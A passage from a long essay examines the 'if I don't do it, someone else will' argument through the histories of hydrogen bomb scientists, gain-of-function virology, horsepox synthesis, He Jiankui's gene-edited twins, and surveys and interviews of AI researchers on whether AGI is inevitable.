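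### Bethe refuses and returns

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come back and work on the Super. Bethe seriously considered it, but turned Teller down after a long talk with his friend Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. Bethe testified in 1954 that the two had agreed that even if their side won, the world left afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve. A letter he wrote to Weisskopf on 31 October 1949 supports this account. In it he called the discussion "most wholesome" and said he felt very much better for it.

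He went back the following summer, after the Korean War began, and spent several months of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to develop the hydrogen bomb. He gave more than one explanation. At the 1954 hearing he said that when he first returned to the problem he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which would have been the best result for everyone. The new design of 1951 ended that hope, and if the Americans had found it, the Russians might too. Years later he told an interviewer that Korea had made him reverse his position. "If I didn't work on the bomb somebody else would," he said, and he thought he might still be a force for disarmament from inside Los Alamos. He added that he sometimes wished he were "a more consistent idealist".

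Bethe's later explanation combines the replacement argument with the participation argument. But when he refused to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949, he certainly knew that somebody else would, because Teller was recruiting everyone he could. The war in Korea and the new design can explain why he chose differently the second time, but a belief he held both times can't. Thinking he was replaceable may have made it easier to go back once he had other reasons.

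He gained some of the influence he had hoped for. He became an important government adviser on arms control and helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. His work on the hydrogen bomb probably made officials more willing to listen to him. By 1963, however, both countries had hydrogen bombs, which he had hoped to prove impossible.

### Would the Soviet Union have built them anyway?

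The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov joined his country's hydrogen bomb project in 1948. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he recalls turning down two earlier invitations to work on nuclear weapons. The third time, nobody asked for his consent, though he says he worked hard on the project by choice. He found the physics superb and believed the work was essential because the world would be safer if both sides had the weapon. He and the American physicist Edward Teller were each building a hydrogen bomb partly because the other's country might build one.

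Sakharov thought that American restraint on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 would have achieved nothing. He believed that Stalin and his circle understood what the weapon could do, and that "nothing could have dissuaded them from going forward with its development". They would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. This is strong testimony against the argument Alvarez remembered Oppenheimer making over lunch, that the Soviet Union would not build a hydrogen bomb if the United States didn't. But Sakharov was a young physicist on a secret project, guessing at the thoughts of leaders he hardly knew. Stalin also died in March 1953, before his scientists had tested any hydrogen bomb, and nobody knows what his successors would have done if the United States had not built one.

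American research also helped to start the Soviet hydrogen bomb project. Los Alamos had begun studying the weapon, known as the Super, during the war, when no rival was working on it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, passed on information about it, including a detailed batch in the spring of 1948. According to the weapons physicist G. A. Goncharov, who wrote a history of the project in the 1990s, the Soviet government responded by ordering more work on the hydrogen bomb, and the group that Sakharov joined was part of that effort. By 1949 the Americans were citing the danger of a Soviet hydrogen bomb as their reason to hurry.

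Even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, the committee's other argument, that the United States could safely come second, may still have been sound. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The dates partly support him. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, 33 months after Truman's announcement and about 20 months after the new design. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller device that used some fusion in August 1953, and its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If the Americans had waited for the August 1953 test and then taken between 20 and 33 months, they would have had a full hydrogen bomb between April 1955 and May 1956, somewhere between seven months before the Soviet Union and six months after it. In the meantime they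 would have had more than a thousand atomic bombs. This assumes that Soviet scientists would have worked at the same speed without an American test to motivate them.

Historians have tried to measure how much the Soviet atomic bomb project gained from spying. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists copied that design for their first test in August 1949. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), puts the saving at one to two years. Spying could not easily have saved much more time, because a shortage of uranium also held the project back for a long time.

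These estimates suggest that Soviet physicists were capable of building a bomb themselves. But they compare what happened with a world in which the Americans still built the bomb and kept its design secret, so they don't show when the Soviet Union would have had one without the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a project. Stalin approved a small one during the war but made it a top priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked. A country recovering from the loss of more than 20 million people would have had good reasons to put off such an expensive gamble if no other country had already built a bomb.

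The historian Richard Rhodes, in an interview for the Nuclear Museum, calls the bomb inevitable because of the way science works. He is probably right that some country would have built one eventually, since physicists in half a dozen countries understood fission by 1940. But the project cost about $2 billion, then an enormous sum, and the American government spent it because it was at war and feared a German bomb, which didn't exist. Without the war or that fear, the first bomb might have come five or twenty years later, and nobody has a good way to narrow that range.

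### Coming to think it right

Sakharov's later career also offers evidence on whether careful people can do good from inside a weapons programme. In the late 1950s he calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people through radiation, and he began pressing his government to limit its tests. In 1962 he tried to stop a test that he thought merely duplicated another. He was by then one of the most honoured scientists in the country, and he telephoned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but the test went ahead. Sakharov writes that he put his head on the table and wept. He had more success that year when he urged officials to accept a ban that left out underground tests, a proposal that became the basis of the 1963 treaty.

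Most weapons scientists never protested. Near the end of the Cold War, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork at Livermore, the Californian laboratory that Teller had helped to found in 1952. His *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes scientists with a wide range of political and religious views, including liberals and regular churchgoers. They had mostly come for the interesting problems, the equipment and a better working life than they expected in a university or a company, and few had agonised over the decision.

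Weapons scientists at Livermore learned the moral case for the work after they arrived. People there took it for granted that nuclear weapons exist to prevent war, so designing them well helps ensure that nobody uses them. Some thought their job more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies do use. Gusterson argues that scientists absorbed this view as much through daily life at the laboratory as through argument. They couldn't discuss the details of their work at home, so their colleagues' opinions mattered a great deal. A designer whose device exploded as predicted under the Nevada desert gained standing and a feeling that people like him had the weapons under control.

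Anyone unconvinced by the laboratory's case for deterrence was likely to leave or never apply, so we can't tell from the people Gusterson met how well it persuaded newcomers in general. Livermore's scientists thought they were doing something good, so they had little need to argue that someone else would do it if they didn't, as Sykes and Matza's theory would predict. They could have made that argument with unusual confidence, because Livermore and Los Alamos competed to design each new warhead, and when one lost, the other built it. Their case for deterrence did rely on the belief that nuclear weapons are here to stay, which MacKenzie and Spinardi dispute.

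## Virologists and genome editors

Weapons designers at Livermore believed that their work helped to prevent war, and virologists who make viruses more dangerous say they do it to prevent pandemics. Virology offers a better test of whether someone else would do the work, because virologists publish their results and laboratories in several countries compete. Scientists or governments have also stopped some of the research three times since 2012. If someone else would have done the work anyway, other laboratories should have taken it up.

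### Two bird-flu experiments

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. They had probably caught it from birds, since it did not spread from person to person. Two laboratories set out to learn whether it could evolve to do so, according to *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets. According to early reports, Fouchier's killed all of them, but he later said that animals in his transmission experiments did not die.

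This was gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or microbe new abilities, in this case the ability to spread between mammals. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that someone could use to do harm. The board reversed its recommendation the following March, and both papers appeared in full within three months.

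### What the virologists said in their defence

Kawaoka defended the work in a January 2012 comment in *Nature*, described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nature*. Fouchier defended it in interviews, including one with the *New York Times*, reproduced in Infowarrior's *Security in Flu Study Was Paramount, Scientist Says*, and one with Conant for National Geographic, *New Gene Map of Deadly Bird Flu Points to Pandemic Concerns* (2014). Some of their arguments are claims of inevitability and some are claims of benefit.

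| Argument | Who made it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flu viruses constantly mutate, and some in the wild already have some of these mutations | Both | Nature may do it anyway |
| Enough is already public for someone to make such a virus | Kawaoka | Other people can do it anyway |
| There will certainly be another flu pandemic | Fouchier | The disaster is inevitable, but the experiment isn't |
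| Knowing the mutations helps people watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines | Both | Benefit |
| Nobody understands what lets a virus spread through the air | Fouchier | Benefit |

Kawaoka made his claim about other people to argue for publishing the details, since he thought cutting them would hinder honest scientists without stopping anyone else. The claim doesn't show that someone else would have done the experiment. Fouchier reassured the public by saying nearly the opposite, that the virus was "not very easy" to recreate and that doing so needed a very sophisticated team. Both men could be right if the information was public but the skill was rare, as MacKenzie and Spinardi found with nuclear weapons. But the harder the work was, the less likely another team would soon have done it.

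Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, mention that other teams had apparently been trying and had failed. If Fouchier had dropped his project, Kawaoka would still have shown at about the same time that such a virus could spread between mammals. If both had dropped out, the other teams' failures suggest that the result might have come much later.

The claim about nature is an unusual inevitability claim because it predicts that the virus will evolve on its own, rather than that another researcher will make it. "Nature is the biggest bioterrorist," Fouchier told the *New York Times*. He had some evidence that H5N1 was evolving toward spreading between people. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, wild strains already contained all the mutations in his virus, though no single strain had them all. Yet by the end of 2025, after H5N1 had spread through American dairy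 herds, it still didn't pass easily between people.

Even if nature might produce the virus, a laboratory that makes it adds a second way for a pandemic to start. Suppose nature has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting an H5N1 pandemic, and the experiments add a 0.1 per cent chance of starting one by accident, raising the total risk to about 1.1 per cent. The experiments save lives only if the knowledge they produce cuts the expected deaths from a pandemic by more than about 9 per cent. So researchers can't justify the work by saying that nature might produce the virus unless they also claim that the work has a benefit.

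Other flu experts doubted that the benefit would come soon. More than a dozen told *Nature* that the work was valuable basic science but that nobody was watching wild viruses closely enough to use it, according to CIDRAP's *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012). In the previous year, laboratories worldwide had submitted partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to the main public database, often months or years after collecting them. Fouchier and Kawaoka later conceded that the benefits "may or may not result in immediate applications".

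The replacement argument also weakens claims of benefit. If another team would have found the same mutations just as soon, Fouchier's work did little to improve the world's defences, even if it also added little danger.

### The virologists stop for a year

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause for 60 days any research likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The chairman of the biosecurity board had promoted the idea with them, and the pause was partly modelled on an earlier moratorium on recombinant DNA, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. They extended the pause at the World Health Organization's urging, and it lasted a year.

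No signatory is known to have broken the moratorium, and no outsider is known to have used it to get ahead. This is good evidence against the claim that no group could agree to stop. But few laboratories did this work, so a small number of people could agree on behalf of most of the field. They also agreed only to a delay, and most wanted to resume the research.

That October, in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that scientists should resume the work wherever their governments and institutions had approved it. They thought it unreasonable to wait for every country to decide, but said that nobody should restart in a country that had not yet decided. They relied on the benefits of the research and did not argue that a rival would do it first. The moratorium ended in January 2013.

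The field then grew. Sylvester (2014) recounts in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* that twenty-two virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* about extending such research to H7N9, another deadly bird flu. Later in 2013, laboratories in Harbin and Maryland published experiments on how other bird-flu strains spread, according to a timeline by Third World Network, a campaign group. A Chinese team also combined H5N1 with the flu strain that had caused the 2009 pandemic. Dando reports in *An accident waiting to happen* that Lord May, a former president of the Royal Society, called this "appallingly irresponsible".

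Other researchers also wanted to do this kind of work, but they published after the moratorium had ended, when Fouchier and Kawaoka were free to work too. Their papers therefore don't show that others step in when the leading researchers hold back. The 2012 moratorium mainly delayed much the same research, by the same people, by a year.

### The American funding pause

In 2014 American government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to trust assurances that the best laboratories were safe.

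That July, scientists in the Cambridge Working Group (2014) called for laboratories to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. The group said that incidents with regulated pathogens had been happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens can be safe and is essential, and that its risks and benefits are hard to assess because results are often unexpected. That is a fair point about basic science, but it means the benefits the group was promising were as hard to assess as the risks.

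The two groups disagreed less than their statements suggest. Two scientists who commented in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) had signed the Cambridge statement, and one had also signed the other group's statement. Both saw important benefits in the research and worried about its safety, but neither supported a moratorium.

In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments that it reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgently necessary work. The *New York Times* later reported that the pause had covered 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had exempted ten of them.

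The pause ended in December 2017 for the health department, which had funded the bird-flu work. Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the department approved two of the frozen projects in 2018 after asking for changes. *Science* reported in 2019 that the two projects came from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. More than three years after the government cut off the money, officials evidently thought nobody else had done work that made the experiments unnecessary. For these projects at least, that is evidence against the idea that somebody else would have done the same work almost as soon.

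Some similar work continued during the pause. NIH helped to fund research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which scientists combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that the project fell outside the pause, on condition that the scientists stop and report back if a new virus grew much better than the original. Critics thought the pause should have covered it. Epstein reports that NIH said this project could not have produced the virus that causes Covid-19, and adds that there is no definitive evidence on whether that virus came from a laboratory or a market. The Wuhan grant shows that the effect of a pause depends heavily on how its scope is defined, though it isn't a clear case of research moving abroad to escape the pause.

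The rules that followed made Fouchier's argument about nature a condition of funding. Under the 2013 framework for H5N1, the government could pay for a more transmissible virus only if a natural evolutionary process could produce it. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. The reasoning is that studying a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory protects people only from a threat created by laboratories. The 2017 rules instead required the virus to be a credible source of a future pandemic, and Epstein complains that the 2024 rules that replaced them omitted the principle.

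In seven years, the health department reviewed just four projects under the 2017 rules. It approved two, funded only the less dangerous part of a third, and rejected the fourth. When Gillum and colleagues asked biosafety staff whether their institutions did research that might create viruses covered by the rules, 63 of the 361 who answered said yes. Some may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. If that doesn't explain the gap, most of this research was escaping review, and nobody could tell from official records whether it had stopped or moved.

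### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a new policy. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 grants, and one of its officials had flagged another 172 in a letter, according to Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation. At least 22 of the suspended grants were for research on tuberculosis.

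The Daily Illini's *UI researcher loses grant funding amid NIH shakeup* (2026) reports that one flu researcher lost a grant for studying how the virus evolves, although he used seasonal strains from about 15 years earlier, to which many people probably had some immunity. In September 2025, after the deadlines for the new policy had passed, Reason (2025) found signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. So the order may have stopped some fairly safe work while missing some of the work its supporters most feared.

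The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment that could have serious consequences for society, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily or bring back an extinct one. It also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of life's molecules. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

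Microbiologists objected to the policy mainly because they saw the research as beneficial. The American Society for Microbiology said that ending these kinds of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

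The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, and it doesn't apply to foreign laboratories that take no American money. It stops American funders from paying for life sciences research in "countries of concern", so a scientist who moved a project to one of those countries would need another funder. The government also says it wants this research to end worldwide, whoever funds it.

By late 2026 it was too early to tell whether other laboratories would take up the stopped work. Agencies had until January 2027 to issue detailed rules, and the 2025 suspensions were to remain until then. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report from September, counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so if another country takes up those projects, that will be weak evidence about whether it would have made a more dangerous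 flu virus.

### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleague Ryan Noyce made a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is probably extinct in the wild and isn't known to be dangerous to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. A company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine paid for the work.

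Evans also wanted to settle whether a virus of this family could be recreated from its published genetic sequence. Some people doubted it, and the question mattered to governments' long debate over whether to destroy the last official stocks of smallpox. Evans reported his result to a WHO committee late in 2016. He told *Science* the following year that the world had to accept that this was possible and work out how to deal with it. He granted that he might have increased the risk by showing it could be done, but said the risk had always been there.

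Evans's defence shows that the technology was possible, but not that somebody else would have done the work as soon as he did. Scientists had made the much smaller polio virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and nobody is known to have done the same with a poxvirus in the following 14 years. Part of the delay was technical, since DNA became much cheaper to make over that period. Still, Evans had no known close rival, unlike Fouchier and Kawaoka.

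Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, argued in 2017 that the experiment had brought the return of smallpox a step closer. One reason is that a demonstration removes a barrier even if it contains no new technique. A group that gives a difficult project a one in three chance of working may decide not to spend years and a lot of money finding out. Once someone has succeeded with a closely related virus, the group can be far more confident that its own effort will work, much as Stalin could be about building an atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

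Evans could reply that governments needed the demonstration for the same reason. Officials who think a threat is hypothetical are slow to pay for vaccines or to regulate companies that sell DNA. This argument is serious, but it is about the experiment's benefits, and its strength depends on whether governments respond faster than the people they fear. Evans might also have persuaded officials privately, though a sceptical committee would have been hard to convince without the experiment.

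### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the twins would resist the virus their father carried. Their children could inherit the changes. Scientists widely condemned the experiment, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent an HIV-positive father from infecting his children at conception.

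He defended himself mostly by citing the benefit to the families. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility to set an example as well as to be first, and that "society will decide what to do next". The first edited children had already been born, so society could no longer decide whether they should be.

*Science* reported in 2019 that a 2017 meeting in Berkeley had influenced He Jiankui. He recalled a speaker there saying that one or two scientists drive many major breakthroughs, and he concluded that somebody has to break the glass. This is nearly the opposite of the replacement argument. A man who thinks a breakthrough depends on one bold person believes that his own choice is decisive, at least for when it happens. In 2023 He told the *Guardian* that he had acted too quickly, which left open whether he should have acted at all.

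Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plan. Matthew Porteus of Stanford said that when He told him about it in early 2018, Porteus spent about half an hour explaining why it was wrong and thought he had dissuaded him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April. In emails that the Associated Press obtained, Mello objected that He was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed, but Mello remained an adviser until the news broke. Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, advised him to get ethical approval, and the university later cleared Quake of wrongdoing.

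Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, was more closely involved. Deem told the Associated Press he had been in China when participants gave their consent, though his lawyers later said he had not done human research on the project.

None of these scientists is known to have warned the public or the Chinese authorities before the births. Some thought they had to keep He Jiankui's plans confidential, some believed that he had listened or had approval, and it wasn't obvious whom to tell. They don't seem to have kept quiet because they thought the technology unstoppable, as MacKenzie's missile critics did. Yet a scientist who knew in February or March might have been able to prevent the experiment with a phone call, far more influence than most researchers have by refusing a job.

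A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. Earlier that year Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, had told *Nature* that he planned to produce edited babies too. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov has announced no births. By the end of 2025 nobody besides He was publicly known to have created a baby from an edited embryo, though American start-ups had begun working on the technology.

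So "someone else will do it" has been a poor short-term prediction about edited babies. But He Jiankui's experiment led to the scandal and prison sentence that frightened others off. If he had held back, another scientist might have gone ahead in 2020 or 2021 without that deterrent.

### What life scientists say they have given up

Surveys can reach scientists who change their plans without telling anyone, whereas public disputes involve a few famous people. In 2009 the American National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science published a survey on dual-use research, which is research that people could also use to do harm. They wrote to 10,000 of the association's life-science members, and 1,954 replied. About 15 per cent of respondents said they had changed what they did because of worries about misuse, though no rule required it. Some had avoided a line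 of research or a collaboration, and others had limited what they told people about their work.

Scientists who worried about misuse were probably more likely to reply. If nobody who didn't reply had changed anything, the true share would be about 3 per cent of those asked. That would still be a fair number of people in a field as large as the life sciences, and hardly any of their decisions would appear in a history of technology. The survey can't show whether others did the work these scientists gave up.

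Many life scientists had never seen a reason to give up any of their research. Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando held 25 seminars on dual-use research in British universities in 2004 and 2005, with more than 600 participants. They found little sign that participants considered bioterrorism a serious threat or thought their own research might contribute to it.

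## AI researchers in surveys and interviews

Few of the biologists in Rappert and Dando's seminars had connected their own work with danger, but AI researchers can hardly avoid hearing that theirs may be dangerous. In what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far, about half agreed that AGI is inevitable. The survey did not include questions about whether someone else would do their work if they stopped, or whether they had taken their jobs for that reason. The available evidence on those questions comes from interviews, nearly all of them anonymous.

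### The University College London survey

A team at University College London emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who wrote the 43,325 AI papers that appeared in an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey in June and July 2024. Only 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 sets of answers, from about 4 per cent of the people it had invited.

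O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of those who responded, 51 per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent did neither. The team didn't define AGI or give a date, so someone who expected it in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both agree. They criticise earlier surveys for asking researchers to forecast the future, but answering their own question also requires a forecast, and a vaguer one. The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings, which is strong wording given that only a bare majority agreed with the statement.

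Respondents also said whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29 per cent agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree. The team also asked what one thing about AI most worried people, and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic. The table compares people who called AGI inevitable with people who said it wasn't. (Existential risk here means the risk of extinction or some comparable disaster, and alignment means getting AI systems to act as people want.)

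| Main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance in a survey of this size. Still, most people in both groups named something else, and the most common worries overall were malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

The link between belief in inevitability and support for speed has more than one possible explanation. Neither the replacement argument nor the participation argument gives anyone a reason to want AI sooner. A researcher who works on AI only because others would do it anyway could still wish that everyone would slow down, as many of the lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter may. So the people who agreed with both statements were probably enthusiasts, who want AI soon and find it easy to believe that it is coming, rather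 than people resigned to AGI. Expecting AI could also have made them want it, since Kay and colleagues found that people can come to like an outcome more when they expect it. A survey that measures both views at the same time can't separate these explanations.

Enthusiasm would also fit the other answers, since 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. If Sykes and Matza were right that people need an excuse only for breaking a rule they accept, most AI researchers in 2024 had little need for one. More than 9 per cent may have been uneasy, though. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard in which 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

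Two-thirds of the London team's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects on the world. Since 51 per cent called AGI inevitable, at least 18 per cent of respondents, or about a third of those who called it inevitable, must have agreed with both statements. These people, at least, don't seem to think inevitability removes responsibility in general. But a respondent who uses AI to study crop diseases may have been thinking of companies rather than himself. Nearly a quarter of the written worries were about other people misusing AI, overusing it or trusting it blindly. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that scientists take responsibility for the research and leave society responsible for its uses, a "division of moral labour" that Bandura would probably have called displacing responsibility.

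The sample's main weakness for studying why people build AGI is that most respondents don't build it. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. The rest worked in industry or the public sector, a group that extends far beyond the frontier labs. A university researcher who says that AGI is inevitable is usually predicting what other people will do. The answers also date from mid-2024, and AI has improved so much since then that the share who agree may well have risen.

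### Whether AGI is possible

Respondents who disagreed that AGI is inevitable may have thought that nobody can build it, or that people could build it but may decide not to. Their written worries suggest that most thought nobody can build it. They were five times as likely as the other respondents to name hype. Only 1 per cent named existential risk or alignment, which should have come up often if many of them had thought AGI possible, dangerous and stoppable, as the writers at MIRI do.

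The question seems to have measured mainly whether people thought AGI was possible, the weakest of the four claims that "inevitable" can express. The meaning changes easily in paraphrase. Tech Brew wrote that researchers agreed AI research "will inevitably lead to" AGI, a claim that leaves open whether governments might stop the research.

Doubts about feasibility were common at the time. In a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues also cite, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Two-thirds of those respondents worked in academia, according to The Decoder. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), and only 27 per cent thought existing machine learning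 methods could produce AGI. Field used a stricter definition of AGI than most people do, requiring it to be better at scientific research than the best human scientists. These findings are consistent with the London result, because someone can think that today's methods will fail and still expect another method to succeed eventually.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would take over AI research. They included seven people who worked at frontier labs, four who had left one, and nine academics. Most of those at the labs saw a fairly clear path to that outcome, in which models that are good at coding gradually become good at research. The academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

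The two groups also differed in what they could comfortably say at work. Lab researchers told the interviewers that they often discussed the subject and that their leaders encouraged it. A doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is typical, some academics who expect AGI may keep quiet about it, which would make the belief look rarer at universities than it is. The London survey, which people could answer privately, may be a better guide to academics' opinions than their conversations with one another.

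Interviewees offered most of the plausible explanations for the gap. A former lab researcher said people inside the labs had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Others said strong believers tend to leave academia for the labs, and sceptics pointed out that labs have investors to impress. Progress since the interviews has supported the view of people at the labs, at least on whether AI could do much of their work. But the other explanations may also be true. A lab that recruits believers and surrounds them with colleagues who agree will produce confident staff whether or not they are right, much as Livermore produced designers who were confident about deterrence.

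Field and colleagues wanted a range of opinions and did not intend to measure how common each one was. They invited 182 people, and found many of the 25 participants through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. Ten came through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. It is therefore unsurprising that 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted people's positions for the charts.

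### Whether anyone could stop it

In one survey question, Field treated AGI as something people can decline to build. He asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Most of the AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". The other respondents were divided, both between and within professions.

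Field also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. The difference makes sense if people were judging how dangerous AGI would be, but it doesn't show whether those who chose "never" thought that was realistic. A researcher could choose "never" on Field's survey and "inevitable" on the London one without contradicting herself. Asking the same people both questions would show how many of them expect something they wish nobody would build.

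The sample was small, and only about 10 per cent of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of respondents, mostly because Field sent the survey to fellows of the safety programme that supported the work. Field based the survey's statements about risk on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, when Vael Gates presented the standard arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

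In the 25 interviews, researchers said more about why they doubt that anyone could impose a limit. The interviewers asked about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Researchers were split on the idea, and even supporters saw problems. One researcher at a frontier lab thought verifying that everybody was complying would be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or more surveillance than anyone could justify. Altman and his colleagues had made much the same point in 2023.

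Not all of these doubts are claims of inevitability. Another researcher at a frontier lab opposed fixed thresholds because AI might cross one without doing any harm, in which case the ban would only have held back progress. Yet this researcher thinks a government can stop a company. Asked what would happen if a lab kept to itself a model that could do AI research, the researcher predicted that "the FBI would raid them". In a survey, this researcher and the one who called verification a nightmare might both say only that they oppose red lines.

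Nearly all the interviewees favoured transparency, such as making companies report how far they have automated their research. This would be odd if they thought nobody could influence what happens. They may have wanted governments to have enough information to act later, or they may just have thought transparency was the easiest thing to ask for.

Field and colleagues label one theme "inevitability". It came up in three transcripts, in which researchers doubted that a lab could keep an advance to itself for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries. Their reasons support the claim that rivals would soon catch up with a lab that had already succeeded. They are weaker evidence that those rivals would have succeeded without a lab to copy, just as Hancock's rubber is poor evidence that he would have succeeded without Goodyear's.

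The interviewers began by asking each person what had brought them to their research and what motivated them. Their paper is about forecasts and policy and does not report the answers, which could have been relevant to the replacement argument.

### "If I don't do it, others will"

Lydia Hagtvedt came closer to asking about motives in *Creating Artificial Intelligence* (2019), her doctoral dissertation in management. She interviewed 64 AI developers in companies and universities about the possible results of their work and how they felt about those results. They all expected some good results and some bad ones, such as weapons, biased systems and lost jobs. She found that 46 of them set limits on their own work because of these expectations and 18 did not.

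One of the 18, whom she calls Mark, made an almost pure version of the replacement argument. He thought it "useless" to try not to develop something, because he was "not that unique" and "If I don't do it, others will." He told her he wanted to do good for the world but cared more about inventing interesting things. He also didn't think his tools would put designers out of work. Mark's belief that he was replaceable may have removed an objection, but it doesn't appear to be why he wanted the job. He resembles Geoffrey Hinton in this, although Mark, unlike Hinton, was probably right that he was replaceable.

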